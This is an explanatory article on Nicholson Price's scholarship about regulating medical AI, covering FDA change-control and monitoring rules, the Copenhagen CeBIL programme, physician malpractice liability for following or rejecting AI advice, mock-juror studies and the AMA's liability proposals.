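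The FDA's database of device problems collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, so a slow loss of accuracy in an AI device may never appear in it. The reports it does receive are often uninformative. Price cited a study of reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, in which 98 percent of the reports concerned five devices and most described the error only as a "malfunction".

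FDA policy has moved some way toward the flexibility Price wanted in 2017. Traditionally, when a company changes its software, it files again to show that the new version is substantially equivalent to the old one. Under guidance from 2025, the company can instead include with its first application a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another filing. For example, under such a plan, the maker of a tool that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could add new smartphone cameras that meet the plan's specifications, but could not start selling the tool directly to patients.

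The agency has not yet authorized any device that changes its own parameters automatically, and acknowledges that it did not design its system for such software. *Can Laws Be Flexible?*, another article on Price's Michigan Law page, is about flexibility in legislation.

The FDA has done less on monitoring. In September 2025 it asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and detect a decline, but the request doesn't require anyone to monitor them. In 2026 it revised its guidance on which software that advises clinicians counts as a medical device. The agency's device rules don't apply to software outside that definition, although Price thinks FDA standards can influence how people handle that software too.

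The FDA can already order a manufacturer to collect data on a device after sale. Paragon Health Institute, a policy group, favors closer inspection after sale only for devices whose consistency is in objective doubt. That would cost less than monitoring every device, but someone first has to notice the problem, and the current reports are a poor way to detect it.

Price would collect more information, including about what works well. If a tool works unusually well for some group of patients, or a hospital finds a better way to fit it into the nurses' routine, he wants other hospitals to learn of it and would make sharing mandatory. As with drug manufacturing, forced disclosure might discourage investment. He suspects it would do little harm here, because hospitals look for such improvements to treat their own patients better and can often find them at low cost. He is more cautious about letting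 large language models adjust themselves every day to new hospital data, which he calls "almost certainly a bad idea".

### Can small hospitals do it?

The main objection to these plans is that small hospitals lack the staff and data to monitor AI. Price largely accepts this. With Mark Sendak and Suresh Balu, he has argued that insurers rarely pay for monitoring, so poorer hospitals cannot afford it and richer ones have little reason to do it. He cites an estimate that validating one kidney algorithm and fitting it into one hospital's routine costs $90,000. That is less than half the cost of developing the algorithm, but a lot for a small hospital that uses several such tools.

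Price proposes sharing the work and finding someone else to pay for it. If the FDA requires safety monitoring, developers and hospitals will have to build reporting systems anyway, and these could carry other information at little extra cost. Medicare and Medicaid could pay for the use of AI on condition that hospitals report how well it works. Hospitals would need the money early enough to build the reporting system, or those that most need help would fail to qualify. Fang and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to provide the monitoring. Hospitals would also need information from developers, and in *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (2023), Price and Cohen propose shifting liability to developers who withhold it.

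Money would not solve the shortage of data. Suppose a tool that normally misses 10 percent of tumors starts missing 20 percent. A clinic that sees 20 tumors a year should expect its misses to rise from two to four. But even a tool that works normally has about a 13 percent chance of missing four or more, so the clinic could not tell a failing tool from bad luck. Fifty such clinics together would see misses rise from about 100 to 200, an increase far too large to be chance.

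Sharing data, as Price proposes, would therefore help small hospitals detect a general decline. It would not necessarily show that a tool works badly at one clinic, the problem he identified in 2019, because good results elsewhere could hide it. The clinic would have to compare its results with those of clinics that have similar patients, staff and equipment, so the shared system would also have to record those details.

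## The Copenhagen partnership and research on physician liability, from 2018

In 2018 Price joined CeBIL, a European research programme that later supported his 2019 article on the liability of physicians who use AI. A centre for biomedical innovation law in the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, also called CeBIL, hosted the programme. Timo Minssen, a law professor there and the centre's founding director, led the programme, which ran until 2023.

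### CeBIL and its funding

CeBIL opened with a conference in Copenhagen on March 5, 2018. According to Cambridge's Centre for Law, Medicine and Life Sciences (2018), the partners included Harvard's law and medical schools, Cambridge and the University of Michigan. They wanted to find the legal obstacles that keep biomedical discoveries from becoming safe and affordable treatments. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School led the study on precision medicine (treatment tailored to the individual patient), working with Price, Minssen and Carmel Shachar of Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center.

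According to CeBIL's *Collaborative Research program in Biomedical Innovation Law*, the study compared American and European law on black-box medicine. Its questions included whether patents hold the technology back, what other rewards might work, and how much control patients should have over the use of their data.

Another of the programme's studies, close to Price's earlier work on secrecy, considered whether drug companies are stuck in a pattern of high secrecy and low innovation. A company that publishes its methods when others don't helps its rivals and gets nothing back, even if every company would be better off once they all published. The researchers planned to look for ways out, such as disclosure through a regulator. Price spoke at the opening conference on the manufacturing of biologics.

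A 2022 speaker biography for AMLD, a machine-learning conference in Switzerland, lists him as a core partner of the Copenhagen centre. It also lists him as co-principal investigator of a Petrie-Flom Center project on the law of AI and precision medicine. He had earlier been a fellow at the center.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation funded CeBIL with a grant of 35 million Danish kroner, then nearly $6 million. The foundation has charitable aims but also controls the drug company Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin. In the funding note to their 2019 article, Price and his co-authors called the programme "scientifically independent", without saying what protects its independence. Before the grant began, Price had argued that makers of biologics should disclose more, a position that does not obviously suit a company like Novo Nordisk. This is some reassurance about his own work, but it does not replace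 a published rule on what the funder may influence.

In late 2023 the Novo Nordisk Foundation awarded up to 50 million kroner, about $7 million, for a second programme, Inter-CeBIL, which runs to 2028. The foundation credited the first programme with more than 200 peer-reviewed articles and five books. Minssen leads the new programme too. It covers medical computing, preparation for pandemics and drug-resistant infections, and sustainable innovation. Michigan is no longer a core partner, according to CeBIL's *Collaboration*. The core partners outside Copenhagen are Harvard, Cambridge and the Technical University of Denmark. CeBIL lists Price as a research fellow, though a more recent biography gives his title as senior fellow.

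The centre has changed its name from the Centre for Advanced Studies in Biomedical Innovation Law to the Centre for Advanced Studies in Bioscience Innovation Law. The new name suits a programme that now extends beyond medicine, and it fits the same abbreviation. Some of the centre's pages use both names.

### When the AI and the standard of care disagree

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) examined physicians' legal liability when a patient is harmed after the physician follows or ignores an AI's advice. Sara Gerke was then a research fellow at Harvard Law School. The article appeared in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, so it reached doctors as well as lawyers.

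Their example is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses AI to recommend the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The AI may recommend the standard dose or an unusual one, and it may be right or wrong. The physician may follow or reject the advice. This gives eight cases, assuming that a physician who rejects one dose gives the other and that the wrong dose harms the patient.

| AI recommends | The AI is | The physician | Patient harmed? | Liability likely? |
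|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Standard dose | Right | Rejects | Yes | Yes |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Follows | Yes | No |
| Standard dose | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | No | No |
| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | No | No |

A malpractice claim requires both an injury and a breach of the standard of care, so only two of the eight cases are likely to end in liability. In both, the physician gave an unusual dose that harmed the patient. One physician had ignored the AI's recommendation and the other had followed it, but this did not affect their liability.

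A physician who gives the standard dose every time is therefore safe from liability, whatever the AI recommends. Suppose the AI recommends an unusual dose for 100 patients and is right for 90 of them. A physician who always follows it harms ten patients and could lose ten lawsuits, while one who always refuses harms 90 and should lose none. The law gives the second physician no reason to change, and the only legally safe way to use the AI is to confirm what the physician already planned to do.

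According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, Price and his co-authors thought this would deprive some patients of the benefit of AI. The loss would grow if AI became better than the best doctors, because its recommendations would then differ from ordinary practice more often, and with good reason.

They also expected that the law might change and, according to MedTech Dive's summary, that AI could become part of the standard of care. A physician who rejected good advice from an AI might then be liable for the resulting injury. But the standard depends largely on what competent physicians do, and they have a legal reason not to be the first to follow unusual advice, so the change could be slow. They urged physicians to learn how the algorithms work and professional organizations to evaluate them. If a specialist society endorsed an algorithm, a physician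 could cite that endorsement in court as well as the software's output.

In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, chief executive of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, described much the same risk as the 2019 analysis, warning that physicians face legal danger if they follow AI advice that departs from the standard of care. But he had seen almost no lawsuits involving AI. The 2019 analysis therefore remains largely untested in court, so researchers have put the question to mock jurors instead.

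### What mock jurors think

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer turned the ovarian cancer example into an experiment. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of about 2,000 American adults. Each person read one of four stories, in which the AI recommended either the standard dose of the drug (900 mg every three weeks) or 4,500 mg, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in all four. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so a higher rating meant a lower risk of liability.

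Participants considered both the dose and the AI's advice, whereas only the dose should have mattered if the 2019 analysis also described how jurors think. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated the physician who accepted it as slightly more reasonable than the one who refused. Tobia and colleagues concluded that malpractice law was unlikely to discourage doctors from using such tools and might encourage them to.

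The same research group, with new members, repeated the experiment online in 2023 and added a German sample, including physicians from four academic hospitals. In Germany a court-appointed medical expert has great influence over the outcome of a malpractice case, whereas in the United States it is often up to a jury. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, reported the results. The average ratings were:

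| AI's advice and physician's decision | Dose given | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual, accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual, rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard, rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020 jurors rated the physician 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the patient got, whether or not that dose was standard (5.77 minus 4.55, or 5.09 minus 3.87). They rated the physician 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose. So the jurors penalized unusual care, as Price and his co-authors would expect, but the benefit of matching the AI's recommendation outweighed that penalty.

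By 2023 the pattern among Americans was the same but much weaker. The AI's agreement added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. The small advantage of accepting unusual advice had shrunk to 0.13 points, and the researchers judged the two choices equivalent. German physicians thought accepting the unusual dose was as reasonable as accepting the standard one. Tacconelli and colleagues concluded that, contrary to predictions, malpractice law need not be a barrier to AI in precision medicine.

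This strains the 2019 analysis at its most important point. If jurors see no difference between accepting and rejecting unusual advice, a physician gains no protection by refusing it. But a rating from one person reading a short story is some distance from a verdict. Price, Gerke and Cohen wrote an invited commentary on the first experiment for the same issue of the journal, under the title *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability for Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

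One reason for doubt is that few malpractice cases reach a jury. If a physician gave the standard dose, the patient may not find a medical expert willing to testify against the physician, and a judge may then dismiss the case. Standard care could therefore protect physicians at a stage the experiments left out. Tobia and colleagues accepted that most claims settle, but pointed out that both sides consider what a jury would probably do when they settle. They also acknowledged that their participants heard no opposing experts, who might well have told them to ignore or trust the AI.

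Both experiments also began with an injured patient. A physician who is confident that the AI is wrong can lower the chance of an injury by rejecting its advice, and this may matter more than how a jury would later judge the decision.

### Hospitals and developers

In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen looked beyond the individual physician and argued that existing negligence law gives weak incentives to use medical AI safely. The systems are complex and opaque, so it is hard to show who made the mistake. For example, a developer can truthfully say that its product did well in testing, while the doctor who relied on it could not have known that it did badly on local patients.

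They proposed to make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, an approach known as enterprise liability. A hospital chooses its software, decides how staff will use it and can compare results across many patients, none of which a single doctor can do. If a developer withheld information that hospitals need, liability would instead shift to the developer, which would give it a reason to disclose.

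Making hospitals liable would take some pressure off doctors, but it might not solve the problem described in 2019, because a hospital that pays for negligence still has to worry about the standard of care and could tell its doctors to ignore unusual advice. Small hospitals would also carry the risk for tools they have little capacity to monitor, unless they could share the monitoring or buy insurance.

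Developers may currently be able to shift liability to doctors by contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) described a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors. The case shows why Price and Cohen wanted a rule that depends on who has the information, since such a license can keep the doctor responsible even if the developer knows far more about the software's weaknesses.

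### Radiologists who overrule the AI

On November 23, 2026, Axios reported that doctors who disagree with AI could face greater legal risk (Bettelheim 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). The main evidence came from an experiment by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each story (Brown University 2025, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*). One version had no AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the problem too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

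In the brain-bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent did when the AI had found it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer.

Participants were more lenient toward the physician when they knew the AI's error rate. For example, when the AI had also missed the bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third if participants knew how often scans cleared by the AI actually show a bleed.

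Error rates matter because a radiologist has to overrule the AI often. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 18 of these along with 50 healthy scans. A good radiologist should reject 50 of the 68 flags. A jury will never hear about those 50 correct rejections, only about a flag that the radiologist rejected and that turned out to be right. Bernstein was concerned that radiologists would protect themselves by ordering more scans and examinations, which cost money and worry patients.

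The result also conflicts somewhat with the 2019 analysis, in which the AI's advice has no effect on liability in the table of eight cases once the patient's treatment is known. In Bernstein's experiment, the radiologist made the same mistake in every version, yet the jurors' judgment still depended on what the AI had found. The comparison is imperfect because missing a visible bleed is different from choosing a dose. But the experiment supports the broader point that fear of liability can distort how doctors use AI. Price and his co-authors worried that doctors would reject good advice, and a radiologist who expects jurors like Bernstein's also has a reason to accept bad advice.

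That is also a problem for anyone who relies on a human in the loop to correct the software, because the human takes a legal risk with every correction. Respondents in other surveys also held doctors mainly responsible. Axios cited Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Jurors may object less to a radiologist who disagrees with the AI than to one who seems to have dismissed its warning. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a follow-up in which Bernstein's team changed how the radiologist worked. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of jurors found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. When the radiologist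 had looked twice, 53 percent did, close to the share in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. A second look would therefore remove most of the added risk, but it would also take some of the time AI is supposed to save.

### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest physicians' group, wants lawmakers to move the risk elsewhere. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses, in which a customer agrees to cover a vendor's legal costs, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

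In November the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. When a hospital, insurer or other organization requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA would hold that organization or the vendor responsible for harmful errors. To explain why, it gave the example of an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, which the physician may have no way to check.

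The AMA has an obvious interest in protecting its members, but its proposal and *Locating Liability* would both shift liability from the individual doctor to organizations, and both treat the developer's information as essential. Price and Cohen would start with the hospital and turn to the developer if the developer withholds information, whereas the AMA looks mainly to developers and vendors, and to hospitals when they make a tool compulsory. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring.

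The protection would directly address one of the two bad outcomes in the 2019 table, in which a physician harms a patient by following unusual advice. It is less clear that it would help Bernstein's radiologists. A radiologist who overrules a correct AI and misses a bleed has made the error personally, and it would be hard to argue that the AI product injured the patient. If the law protected doctors only when they followed the AI, they would have another reason never to disagree with it.

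### Current posts outside the law school

Price is now a professor at the University of Michigan Law School and a professor of learning health sciences at the university's medical school. That field studies how hospitals and clinics can use the records of their own care to improve it, an approach similar to the one he has proposed for monitoring medical AI. Besides his senior fellowship in Copenhagen, he is a Celadon Fellow at Seoul National University's Center for Trustworthy AI.
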